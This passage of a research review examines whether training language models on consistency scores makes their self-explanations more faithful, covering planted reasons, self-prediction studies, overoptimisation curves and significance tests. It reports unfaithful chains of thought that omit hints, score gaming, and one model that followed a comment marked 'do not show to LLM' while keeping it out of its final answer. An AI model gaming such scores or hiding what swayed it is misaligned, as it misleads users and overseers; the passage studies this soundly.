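The scores are the raw numbers the model assigns to particular outputs. An effect of 0 means copying made no difference, and 1 means it fully reproduced the source's output. If the answer and the explanation depend on the same internal values, a copy that strongly affects one should strongly affect the other.

Across positions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.89 for the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 for the model trained without it and 0.20 for the untrained model. After training, the answer and the explanation depended on much the same internal values, more so in the model whose explanations followed its behaviour. This is the only evidence in either study that doesn't rest on outputs alone. It doesn't establish that the model derives its explanation from its answer, because both could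 depend separately on the same internal representation of the question and the hint.

Guo and colleagues also repeated the analysis using the answer the model gives without the hint, which is what the explanation has to state. The effects were correlated when they copied from a question where the hint mattered into one where it didn't, but not in the opposite direction. They have no explanation for the asymmetry, though they note that this comparison is noisier because the copied positions don't correspond exactly.

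### How accurate do the labels need to be?

Guo and colleagues suspected that coupling depends on how well the labels agree with the model's behaviour at each point in training. Several experiments with the hint task support this. When the researchers varied the penalty strength λ, coupling appeared once λ reached about 0.005, which was also the point at which the model's behaviour began to stay much closer to the original.

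Another experiment used new labels at every training step, some of them deliberately wrong. Explanations matched current behaviour better than original behaviour when at least 70% of the labels were correct, and their accuracy collapsed at 60% or below. A model trained on mostly current labels would be expected to describe its current behaviour, so the more useful finding is that it tolerated up to 30% wrong labels.

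The 70% threshold probably isn't general. Guo and colleagues found it at five times their usual learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model. At the usual rate, wrong labels did little damage, so they couldn't locate a threshold.

An experiment with another model's labels supports the same conclusion. The original Qwen and a Llama model agreed on only 53% of the explanation labels, yet a Qwen model trained entirely on Llama's labels still described its own behaviour better than Llama's. It evidently didn't just learn to describe Llama, though Llama's labels were a poor substitute for its own, lowering its accuracy from 88% to 69%.

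Varying the learning rate produced the clearest evidence against the hypothesis. Higher rates made the model drift further from its labels, which should have weakened the coupling. Explanations did become less accurate about both the model's current behaviour and its original behaviour, but the gap between the two accuracies widened. At half the usual rate, there was no gap.

The gap may widen partly because behaviour has changed on more of the questions. If explanations match the new behaviour in 80% of disagreements and the old behaviour in 10%, the gap is 7 percentage points when behaviour has changed on 10% of the questions, and 28 points when it has changed on 40%. The result still counts against the hypothesis, which predicts that explanations should stop favouring the new behaviour as the labels become less accurate.

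The training method mattered too. Guo and colleagues usually updated all of a model's weights, but they also tried LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead. The rank of these matrices limits how complex a change they can make. Coupling was absent at ranks up to 80 and appeared at 96, although behaviour drifted at every rank. Karvonen and colleagues used rank 64, and Cheah and colleagues used rank 32 for their yes-or-no training, so coupling may not have occurred in either study. But the tasks differ, and nobody has tested this directly. Guo and colleagues conclude that several factors probably interact and that their account is incomplete.

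### Explanations of newly learned behaviour

Developers rarely train a model on explanations alone, so Guo and colleagues also combined this training with data that changed the model's behaviour in other ways. In one experiment, they taught it answers to nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen". Although the training data included no explanations for these questions, the model correctly explained the effect of hints for 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on and 79.8% of new ones. A model without the nonsense training explained these behaviours only at chance.

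The next tests used more realistic data, including ordinary chatbot conversations, unusually warm responses that tend to make models more agreeable, and blunt refusals of harmful requests. In all four combinations tested, explanations matched the changed behaviour better than the original behaviour. Other training often has side effects, and developers could learn about some of them from a model whose explanations stay current, without needing new labels. In one combination, however, accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell by about 5 percentage points.

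These results are strong evidence that the model does more than imitate a fixed set of labels, because imitation can't easily account for correct explanations of behaviour that the labels never described.

A narrower skill could account for these results, however. Each question names the cue and asks what the model would answer without it. The model can respond by ignoring the cue, answering the original question again, and comparing the result with the answer it gave. Binder and colleagues proposed a similar mechanism called self-simulation. If training changes the model's answers, the simulated answers change too, so the explanations stay current without new labels.

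That would still be accurate self-knowledge, and it is more than the letter comparison that might explain the results with user opinions. But it depends on someone else pointing out the cue. A user who wants to know why a model rejected a job application usually has no particular cue in mind, so the model would have to find the influential detail itself. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single cue-based task, and they leave open whether broader training would generalise the same way.

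Karvonen and colleagues tried something similar with more varied behaviour. They repeated their yes-or-no training of the small Qwen model with an added KL penalty, to keep its ordinary behaviour fixed. The penalty kept the model about as close to the original as if they had only stored its weights at lower precision, but it didn't improve the model's predictions of its own behaviour. They think this is unsurprising, because they had found no sign that the model used privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. If a model predicts its behaviour from general patterns in the training data, small changes in that behaviour should make little difference to its accuracy.

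The penalty may still be worth using because it kept the old labels valid and preserved the model's ability to reason before answering, which the same training without the penalty had damaged. A developer could therefore add explanation training with the penalty at the end of a model's development with little risk of changing its behaviour.

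## Tests on models whose reasons are known

In experiments with cues and inserted words, researchers infer what influenced a model from changes in its answers. They can reduce the guesswork by supplying the reason themselves, such as a false fact or an unusual preference. After confirming that the model's answers follow from it, they can check whether its explanations report it. They can also check whether a consistency score ranks a true explanation of an answer above a false one.

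### Same answer, different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested seven scores on pairs of explanations, which they made as follows:

1. Take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. Give one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both copies should now answer "no".
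3. Write an explanation to match each copy, such as "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer".
4. Score both explanations on the first copy. The one about a researcher is faithful to that copy, so it should score higher.

A score's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher, so guessing would give 0.5. In the main experiments, the researchers put the false facts in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves instead of having the models generate them. Other tasks worked similarly. In one, a model counting the fruits among a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit will still answer "two" if it treats countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture.

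The table shows diagnosticity for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The last task required several facts per question.

| Score | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma | Several facts, Qwen | Several facts, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
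| Early Answering | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Filler Token | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Adding Mistake | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Word insertion | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The table omits a fourth task, on analogies, because editing probably failed to plant the intended facts in the models. Zaman and Srivastava checked which explanation each edited model assigned a higher probability. It was the faithful one nearly always for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies.

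No score was significantly better than guessing on every task with both models. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.5 in all eight combinations of task and model and significantly so in five, but its best result was only 0.61. The fact-checking results deserve the most weight because the planting clearly worked on that task. There, Filler Token picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen but only 28% for Gemma. Sun and colleagues used Filler Token and the other three corruption tests as training targets. If the scores were reversed in their models as Filler Token was for Gemma, selecting the highest-scoring chains of thought would have favoured unfaithful ones. They could not check this because their models had no planted reasons.

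The researchers suggest that cutting off an explanation can leave nonsensical text, and that the score then reflects the model's reaction to unusual input. Another possible cause is that a true explanation repeats information the model already has, so deleting it changes little. PEX, which wasn't among the seven scores, might also do poorly on these pairs, because calling Rihanna a lawyer also supports the answer "no".

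The scores near zero mostly reflect ties, which count as failures. Because of ties, even a score that gave each explanation 0 or 1 at random would reach only 0.25. The word-insertion test may have tied every time, since an explanation written in advance is unlikely to mention a word inserted later. Ties also explain much of the reported advantage of continuous scores over yes-or-no ones. For Qwen on fact-checking, Filler Token's score rose from 0.008 to 0.824 when the researchers measured the change in probability instead of whether the answer flipped.

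They also planted the facts by editing the models' weights, and report that results from the two ways of planting facts agreed strongly, with a correlation of 0.91 on fact-checking. But without the two scores that were near zero under both methods, the correlation is about −0.4. Filler Token's score for Qwen, the best in the table, fell from 0.82 to 0.46 when the researchers planted the fact by editing weights.

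### A known cause with an unknown route

When a hint changes a model's answer, the experimenter knows that the hint mattered but not how, so the reason is only partly known. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, the same two researchers gave models three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, metadata containing an answer, and black squares marking an option. When small models switched to the hinted answer, at least 80% of their chains of thought didn't mention the hint.

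The researchers then applied Filler Token and the unlearning test to these chains of thought that left out the hint. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, up to 60% passed Filler Token, and in every setting at least half of those the researchers could evaluate passed the unlearning test. Chains of thought from a Gemma model did relatively well on Filler Token but poorly on the unlearning test. The researchers conclude that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

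Passing either test shows that the answer depended on something in the text or on related knowledge, but a reader would still not learn about the hint. The unlearning test was also easy to pass, since a chain of thought passed if erasing any one step changed the answer. In the researchers' own earlier experiment, Filler Token did not reliably identify which explanation was true.

Their mediation analysis is more informative. It starts from the probability of the hinted answer when the model sees the plain question and its original reasoning, and measures two effects:

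- Direct effect: the change when the hint is added but the reasoning stays the same.
- Indirect effect: the change when the hint stays out but the reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote after seeing the hint.

If the probability starts at 10% and rises to 30% with the hint or to 35% with the new reasoning, the direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 25. For the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The reasoning therefore helped to produce the answer even when it didn't mention the professor. But a one-sided argument for the professor's answer would have the same effect, and a reader would want to know where that argument came from.

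The researchers also sampled many responses per question. For Gemma, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the professor was close to 90%, which they take as further evidence of incompleteness. If the samples were independent, a 13% chance of a mention in each would produce that result. Most users read only one response. The researchers argue that the steady rise with more samples is evidence against occasional, random honesty, but the chance of at least one mention can only rise as samples are added. A more informative result is that for small models the rate barely rose for metadata and black squares. The researchers acknowledge that separating some of the possible explanations would require a setting in which they know which reasoning pathway the model used.

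### Preferences with known weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini numerical preferences by fine-tuning them to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Every option had five attributes, and each character had a random weight for each attribute. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights.

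Here is an invented example with three attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Flat A has a price of 0.9, light of 0.5 and noise of 0.6. Flat B has 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3. The character likes high prices and light but dislikes noise, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.4:

score of A = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.45

score of B = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.33

A model that has learned these weights picks A. A single choice reveals little, but a logistic regression over many choices can estimate the weights the model actually uses. The researchers then ask the model to state its weights, in a separate conversation so that it can't read them off its choices. Suppose the regression recovers the planted weights exactly:

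| | Price | Light | Noise | Choice implied | Correlation with weights used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights used | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 | A | – |
| Accurate report | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | A | 0.99 |
| Common-sense report | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 | B | 0.14 |

The common-sense report sounds more plausible, since most buyers prefer low prices, but it describes a different decision-maker.

Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also used 100 new characters to test preferences that nobody had planted. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models stated and the weights they used.

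| Preferences and stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Not planted, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Not planted, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which hadn't learned the preferences, could hardly guess them, so common sense doesn't explain the 0.54 and 0.50. After GPT-4o was trained on reports, its stated weights accounted for 55% of the variance, up from 29%. This is good evidence that training can make reports more accurate, but the training used the correct weights, which nobody has outside such experiments, rather than a consistency score.

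The gain also transferred to preferences that nobody planted, which is encouraging but harder to interpret. Many other models would probably guess the preferences a model has when it chooses a cereal for Jean Valjean, so the training may have taught the models to express common sense on a numerical scale. Comparing their reports with another model's guesses would show how much of the gain depended on self-knowledge, but the study doesn't include this comparison for the unplanted preferences.

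### Explaining oneself and explaining another model

In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict properties of its own responses and trained a second model to predict the first model's responses from the same facts. Earlier researchers had used this kind of comparison to test whether models know which questions they can answer. If the first model predicts itself better than the second does, it may have privileged access to information about itself. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% when predicting itself, and Llama scored 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o. More training data didn't close the gap.

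The advantage disappeared on a task closer to faithfulness, which was to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answer. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5% of the time.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, extended the comparison to facts about a model's internals. They established these facts by experiment instead of planting them, and trained models to state three kinds:

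- What activates an internal feature. If a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". A language model grades each description against a reference.
- What happens when internal values from one sentence replace those in another, such as copying from a sentence about Rome into one about Paris. The explanation must state whether the output changes and what it becomes.
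- What happens when a hint is removed from an exam question, scored in the same way.

The scores in the table are out of 100. The model being explained was Llama 3.1 8B for features and Qwen3 8B for the other two. In each case, the other model served as the outside model.

| Fact explained | Model trained to explain itself | Outside model with the same training | Untrained model explaining itself |
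|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| Copied internal values | 64 | 54 | 5 |
| Removed hint | 83 | 58 | 9 |

Models explained themselves better than other models did in all three cases, but some of the advantage comes from the explainer being similar to the model it explains, rather than being the same model. The older Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1's features as well as Llama 3.1 did, at 77. For features, the explainer has to read a vector taken from the other model, which is harder if the two models represent information differently. After Li and colleagues trained a translation between the vectors of Llama 3.1 8B and its 70-billion-parameter version, the larger model's score rose from 64 to 74. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for the similarity between two models' predictions and reaches the conclusion in its title.

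The hint task doesn't require reading another model's vectors, and it has the largest gap, 25 points. But self-simulation could explain this gap, because an outside model that answers the question again without the hint gets its own answer, which may differ from what the studied model would answer.

As in several earlier studies, each trained model explains an earlier copy of itself. The reference descriptions of features were slightly worse than the trained model's descriptions at predicting when features would activate, so the true reason is only approximately known.

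### Accurate choices can come long before accurate reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the preference experiment with open-weight Qwen3 models, whose internals they could examine. Models of all sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters learned to choose correctly, but only the largest began to report the planted weights. A further run with the 32-billion-parameter model, which was not trained to report anything, showed that a model can act on a reason well before it can state it. At step 1,000, the model's choices correlated with the planted preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at about 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

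The researchers distinguished an accurate report from a grounded one, which has the same cause as the behaviour it describes. To test for grounding, they trained small add-on modules on new characters, starting from either the early or the late version of the model. They estimated how much each part of a module contributed to the choices and to the reports, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of estimates.

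This is also a consistency score, but it compares internal contributions and doesn't use what the report states. Across 32 pairs of modules, it averaged 0.34 for modules with accurate reports and 0.08 for those with inaccurate ones. If the scores were normally distributed with the published spreads, a random module with accurate reports would outscore a random one with inaccurate reports about 82% of the time. That is much better than most scores did on the edited models.

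But in this comparison, every accurate module was built on the late version and every inaccurate one on the early version, so the score might reflect some other effect of longer training. Atkinson and colleagues also warn that the score separates groups better than individuals, and that an accurate module with a low score might report correctly for unrelated reasons.

### Planting a reason and then training on consistency

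Pres and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the central question. They trained a Llama model to write sequences of flips for 100 named imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads. The model also learned to state the probability for 50 of the coins, but saw only flips for the other 50.

They then trained the model's reports on 40 of the flips-only coins. The consistency reward was the log-probability of the model's own flips, calculated as if its stated probability were true. Suppose 70% of the model's flips for a coin are heads. The average reward per flip is then −0.69 if the model states a probability of heads of 0.5, −0.61 if it states 0.7, and −0.76 if it states 0.9. The accurate report gets the highest reward, so the training doesn't need to use the planted probability.

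The researchers measured how closely the reports matched the planted probabilities with R². A perfect match scores 1, and stating the average probability for every coin scores 0. Consistency training raised R² from −0.40 to 0.60 on the 40 coins. On ten coins left out of this training, R² reached 0.63, close to the 0.69 of a model trained on the correct probabilities of the other 90 coins. Drift in the model's flips can't explain the match, because the planted probabilities never change.

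This is the clearest case in which training on consistency made reports more accurate, though conditions were favourable. The model had already learned from 50 correct examples what a report should contain, and the reward is unusually hard to game because a vague or wrong number lowers it. Ten held-out coins are also too few for a precise estimate. The same group had more trouble with written explanations. When they trained a model to describe how it handles sensitive requests, a simple version of the method often collapsed, with the model reporting that it was following the principle "be safe". Structured prompts, extra rewards and a panel of judges with conflicting ethical views helped prevent this. Afterwards, the explanations' normalised simulatability gain on new requests rose from −0.09 to 0.81, but there was no planted rule to check them against.

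No study published by December 2026 appears to have planted a hidden reason for a model's answers, trained the model's written explanations on a score such as PEX or attribution agreement, and then checked whether the explanations included the planted reason.

### Are planted reasons too simple?

A coin has one hidden number and each of Plunkett's characters has five weights that are added together, whereas a verdict on a hotel review may depend on more overlapping influences than a short text could list. A score's success with coins is therefore weak evidence that it works on hotel reviews. Failure should be more informative, because if a score can't separate a true explanation from a false one when the reason is a single known fact, there is little basis for trusting it when the reason is complicated. That argument seems sound for the fact-checking results, where the models learned the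 planted facts and no score clearly beat guessing by more than a few points on both models.

Tests with planted reasons rely on those reasons being at least as easy to report as natural ones, which isn't always true. Before learning random preferences, all but the smallest of the Qwen3 models that Atkinson and colleagues tested could report their preferences better than chance. Afterwards, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models' reports correlated negatively with their choices. Random preferences often contradict common sense, so a model might act on the new preference while still reporting the old one.

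How researchers plant a reason can also affect how accurately a model reports it. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model, it reported its planted preferences much more accurately than when they also trained the later layers. They suspect that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for the layers that produce the report to use it. A model may therefore fail to report a planted preference because of where training stored it, so planting the same reason in several ways would make such a failure easier to interpret.

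## How to design a check of a claimed gain

Planting a known reason in the model gives the strongest check, but a team that trains a model for ordinary use rarely knows any of the model's reasons. It has to rule out, one by one, the ways a score can rise without the explanations becoming more faithful. Suppose a team uses DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model that detects fake hotel reviews, with a log-odds score as the target. The score rises, and the team wants to claim that the explanations have become more faithful.

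### 1. Fix the tests before training

The team first writes down which held-out tests it will run, which of them will decide the claim, and how large a gain would matter. Otherwise it could run many tests and report whichever one improved. If training did nothing, at least one of six independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would still show a gain about a quarter of the time.

At least one test should work by a different mechanism from the target score. For example, a log-odds score and Early Answering can both rise simply because the model has become more confident. A simulator that predicts the model's verdicts on changed reviews doesn't use that confidence. If the target score were a simulator's accuracy, the different test would use unlearning or activation patching.

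It also helps to run both the target score and the held-out test on the original model's explanations. If the two are unrelated before training, as LIME and LIG were, a later gain on the target score that doesn't carry over to the held-out test isn't evidence of gaming.

Finally, the data needs to be split into three parts. Admoni and colleagues trained on 70% of their questions, used 20% to choose between models, and kept the remaining 10% for the final results.

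### 2. Train comparison models

If the team compares the trained model only with the original, it can't tell what caused a gain. Three comparisons narrow this down:

- **A prompt that describes the test.** If the original model does as well with this prompt, training taught it little that it couldn't already do on request.
- **SFT on the highest-scoring explanations.** This shows whether practice at writing such explanations is enough, without low-scoring ones for contrast.
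- **DPO on random pairs.** The team uses the same pairs but tosses a coin to decide which explanation to prefer. Any gain must then come from the extra training itself.

The prompt has to be a serious attempt to elicit faithful explanations. Hase and Potts tried four prompts on their largest Qwen model. In one they asked for an exhaustive account of the reasoning, and in another they quoted Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness. The most effective prompt described how the simulation test worked. They also reran an earlier training method, verbalization fine-tuning, which trains a model on reasoning rewritten to mention a cue's influence. It raised G-mean by 5 points, while their own method raised it by 27.

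The comparison models should get as many training examples and updates as the main model, and as much tuning, because a carefully tuned method will often beat a carelessly tuned one.

### 3. Separate changed answers from changed explanations

The answers may also have changed to fit the explanations. To test this, the team can have the trained model explain the original model's verdicts, give a second simulator the verdicts without the explanations, and look separately at the reviews where the original and trained models disagree.

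To test whether training changed the model's behaviour, the check has to recompute the influence labels by running the trained model on each review with and without the changed detail. Guo and colleagues count behaviour as unchanged only if both answers are the same as before training. Overall accuracy is a much weaker check, because a model can stay 94% accurate while different details sway it. Models also change their answers by chance, so each version of a review needs several runs.

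### 4. Control for length, restated answers and the scorer

Length alone can change a score, so the team should compare old and new explanations of similar length or give both models the same word limit. Correcting for length during training isn't a substitute. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), such a correction changed how win rates varied with the amount of training, but it didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

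To check whether the gain comes from restating the answer, a team can delete every sentence that gives the answer from the explanations written before and after training, then compute the target score again. If most of the gain disappears, training mainly taught the model to restate its answer.

The next step is to replace the simulator with models from other families, including at least one weaker and one stronger than the original. The program that detects mentions should be replaced in the same way. Sun and colleagues left hint-based tests out of their study because the results depend on how one identifies an acknowledgement. Ferreira and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to detect acknowledgements and checked its judgements by hand. Whoever checks the judgements shouldn't know which model wrote each explanation.

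### 5. Test unseen changes and read the texts

A model may have learned a phrase for each cue in its training data. New questions with the same cues won't reveal this, so the check also needs new cues and new kinds of change, such as removing a fact if training only inserted words. Some of the cues should agree with the model's answer without having influenced it.

Then someone should read perhaps 50 pairs of old and new explanations, chosen at random rather than for their large gains.

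Reading the explanations from before and after training can show why a score improved. In one of Hase and Potts's examples, GPT-OSS had to decide whether a man with a backpack, looking at white objects on the ground, must be hiking. Before training, it answered no because he might be on a street. The simulator therefore expected a yes when the question was changed to put him on a mountain trail, but the model still said no. After training, the model explained that he might just be standing there, and the simulator predicted correctly. The score improved here because the model gave a different reason, which also fits its answer to the changed question.

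The score also misses whether the final answer discloses what influenced it. In another example, a physics question contained a comment that marked the wrong answer as correct and added "do not show to LLM". The trained model wrote in its reasoning that the comment seemed wrong and that it would follow the comment anyway, which was enough for the simulator. But it also wrote that it must not show the note. Someone who saw only the final answer would learn nothing about the comment, so the team should decide in advance which text its users will see.

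### The optimisation curve

These checks all examine a model at one point in its training, whereas an optimisation curve shows how the target score and the score on a held-out test change as optimisation gets stronger. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the method for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They couldn't afford enough human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose and then fell.

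The simplest way to draw such a curve requires no training. For each question, the team samples n explanations, keeps the one with the highest target score, and runs the held-out test on it. Larger values of n mean stronger optimisation. The usual measure of strength is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the selected explanations and the model's ordinary ones:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula above comes from ranking all the explanations the model might write by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. An ordinary explanation is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n is n × u^(n−1) times as likely as an ordinary one to have rank u, because the other n − 1 must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the selected explanations gives the formula.

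With n = 16 samples, KL = 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With 2, 4 and 8 samples, it is 0.19, 0.64 and 1.20 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives an upper bound and that the true divergence can be much smaller. In their example, a model has only two possible outputs, each equally likely, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, however many samples one takes. The divergence is also capped when scores are either 0 or 1. If half of a model's explanations pass, choosing the best of 16 mostly means picking a random passing one, and the divergence is 0.69 instead of the formula's 1.84. For long explanations with finely graded scores, ties and repeated texts are rare, so the formula should be nearly exact.

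For best-of-n selection, the 2022 study found that the true score followed this curve, where d is the square root of KL:

true gain = d × (α − β × d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.3, the gain rises from 0.61 with 4 samples to 0.80 with 16, peaks at 0.83 with about 43, and falls to 0.66 with 1,000. A team that stopped at 16 samples would see only the rise. The researchers chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 samples and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

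KL divergence is a poor way to compare training methods, since reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same gain. Plotting the true score against the target score instead made the two methods look much more alike. A team that trains with DPO can make this plot from models saved at several points during training.

The point where the held-out score stops rising while the target score continues to rise is more important than the point where the two lines first separate. The first separation means little because the scores have different units, and even after the team rescales them, noise alone makes the held-out score rise more slowly. If true quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, true quality rises by half a point for every point on the target score, and it never falls.

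In some cases the held-out score never rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features of its text. That reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. During the second half of training, the surface reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03.

Ferreira and colleagues drew the closest thing to such a curve for explanations, using an ordinary reward model and up to 16 samples. On BiasQA, the profession's effect on the rate of stereotypical answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points, nearly twice the increase in admissions.

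Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far optimisation can usefully go. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter model, then selected from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. Their theory limits the true gain to roughly this amount:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of KL and ln M)

M is the number of comparisons, and σ is the standard deviation of true quality among the model's ordinary responses. With 16 samples, the KL part limits the gain to 1.9σ. The ln M part means that further optimisation is useless once the information in the comparisons is used up. In the paper's main experiment, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain and ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes between the two.

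The second limit doesn't apply directly to best-of-n selection with a log-odds score, because that score isn't learned from comparisons. It might apply to DPO, which learns from a limited number of pairs, but Aouad and colleagues tested only methods that select or reweight sampled responses.

### Is the gain larger than chance?

Suppose a simulator's accuracy rises from 80% to 82% on 2,000 changed reviews. If the team treats the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

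√(0.80 × 0.20/2,000 + 0.82 × 0.18/2,000) = 0.0124

and z = 0.02/0.0124 ≈ 1.6. A difference this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time, so it isn't significant by the usual 5% standard.

But both models faced the same reviews. McNemar's test uses only the ones where the outcome changed. If 80 predictions went from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, then

z = (80 − 40)/√(80 + 40) ≈ 3.7

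which would arise by chance less than once in 3,000 tries. The 1,880 unchanged predictions contain no information about which model is better, and leaving them out removes a lot of noise. The advantage depends on how few predictions changed. With 328 improvements and 288 deteriorations, accuracy still rises by 2 points, but z is back to 1.6. Guo and colleagues used an exact version of this test.

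Even a z of 3.7 for the difference between two models doesn't show that the training method works, because another run with a different random seed (which changes, for example, the order of the training examples) might give a different result. Suppose five runs improve accuracy by 2.0, 0.4, −0.6, 1.5 and 0.2 points. The average is 0.7 with a standard error of 0.47, so the 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 2.0. That interval includes zero, so the method may have no effect, even though the first run looked convincing on its own.

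Hase and Potts ran each experiment with five seeds. To calculate significance, they repeatedly resampled both the test questions and the seeds, which accounts for variation in both. Repeating a run can be cheap. Their small demonstration with a 20-billion-parameter model costs about $6.25 and takes two and a half hours, so five runs would cost about $31.

### How to read the pattern of results

The table assumes that the target score has risen.

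| Other results | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| All held-out tests flat | The model exploits the scorer, or the tests never measured the same thing as the target |
| DPO on random pairs gives the same held-out gain | A general effect of the extra training |
| Simulation up, outcome-only simulation up equally | The answers became more predictable |
| Gain disappears when the original model's answers stay in place | The answers moved to fit the explanations |
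| Explanations match the old behaviour where old and new differ | The model learned to describe its former self |
| Admissions rise equally whether or not the cue mattered | The model admits influence indiscriminately |
| Gain appears only with the simulator used in training | The explanations suit that simulator |
| Gain on trained cues, none on new ones | The model learned a template for each cue |
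| Held-out test rises, then falls with further training | Overoptimisation after a real or apparent gain |
| Gain on tests with different mechanisms, with the original answers in place, above all comparison models | More faithful explanations, at least for the kinds of influence tested |

Several of these can be true at once, so the team should estimate how much of the gain each one accounts for.

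### A worked example

Here are invented results for the team with the hotel reviews. Its main held-out test is a simulator's accuracy on 2,000 changed reviews. The last column shows what the explanations contribute, which is the difference between the previous two columns. The results for trained models are averages over five seeds.

| Model | Target score | Accuracy with explanation | Accuracy with verdict only | Contribution |
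|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.5 | 74% | 70% | 4 points |
| Original, test described in prompt | −0.3 | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| SFT on best explanations | 0.6 | 76% | 71% | 5 points |
| DPO on random pairs | −0.2 | 76% | 72% | 4 points |
| DPO on target score | 2.4 | 82% | 75% | 7 points |

Accuracy with the explanation rose from 74% to 82%. But accuracy with the verdict alone rose by 5 points, so most of the gain came from verdicts that were easier to predict. The explanations' contribution rose by the other 3 points. DPO on random pairs didn't raise that contribution, so extra training doesn't account for it.

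When the trained model explains the original model's verdicts, the contribution is 6 points, so about 2 of the 3 points remain with the answers held fixed. The trained and original models disagree on 300 of the changed reviews. On those, the simulator's prediction matches the trained model's verdict 171 times and the original model's 129 times, so the explanations fit the trained model somewhat better than the original.

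Deleting sentences that restate the verdict lowers the target score from 2.4 to 1.1 for the trained model and from −0.5 to −0.6 for the original. The gain from training shrinks from 2.9 to 1.7, so restatement accounted for about 40% of the gain. Simulator accuracy hardly changes because the simulator's input already includes the verdict.

The five runs had contributions of 8, 6, 7, 8 and 6 points, which gives a 95% interval of 5.8 to 8.2 for their mean. If the team ignores the uncertainty in the other rows, the whole interval is above the original model's 4 points, but it includes the 6 points from the prompt. A second simulator gives similar results. On a kind of change that training didn't include, moving a complaint from the start of a review to the end, the contribution is 3 points both before and after training.

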